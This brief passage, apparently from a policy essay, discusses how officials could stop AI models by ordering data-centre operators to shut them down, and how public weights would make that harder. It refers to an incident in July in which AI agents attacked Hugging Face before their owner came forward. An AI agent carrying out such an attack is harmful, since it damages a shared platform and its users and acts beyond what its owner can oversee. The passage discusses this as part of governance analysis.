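If the weights had been public, a power over data centres would have remained more useful, because an official can order an operator to stop a model no matter who is running it. But officials would have had to find each site without the one advantage they had in July, when the agents' owner eventually recognised them and came forward. Anyone could have been running the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and that person might never have come forward.
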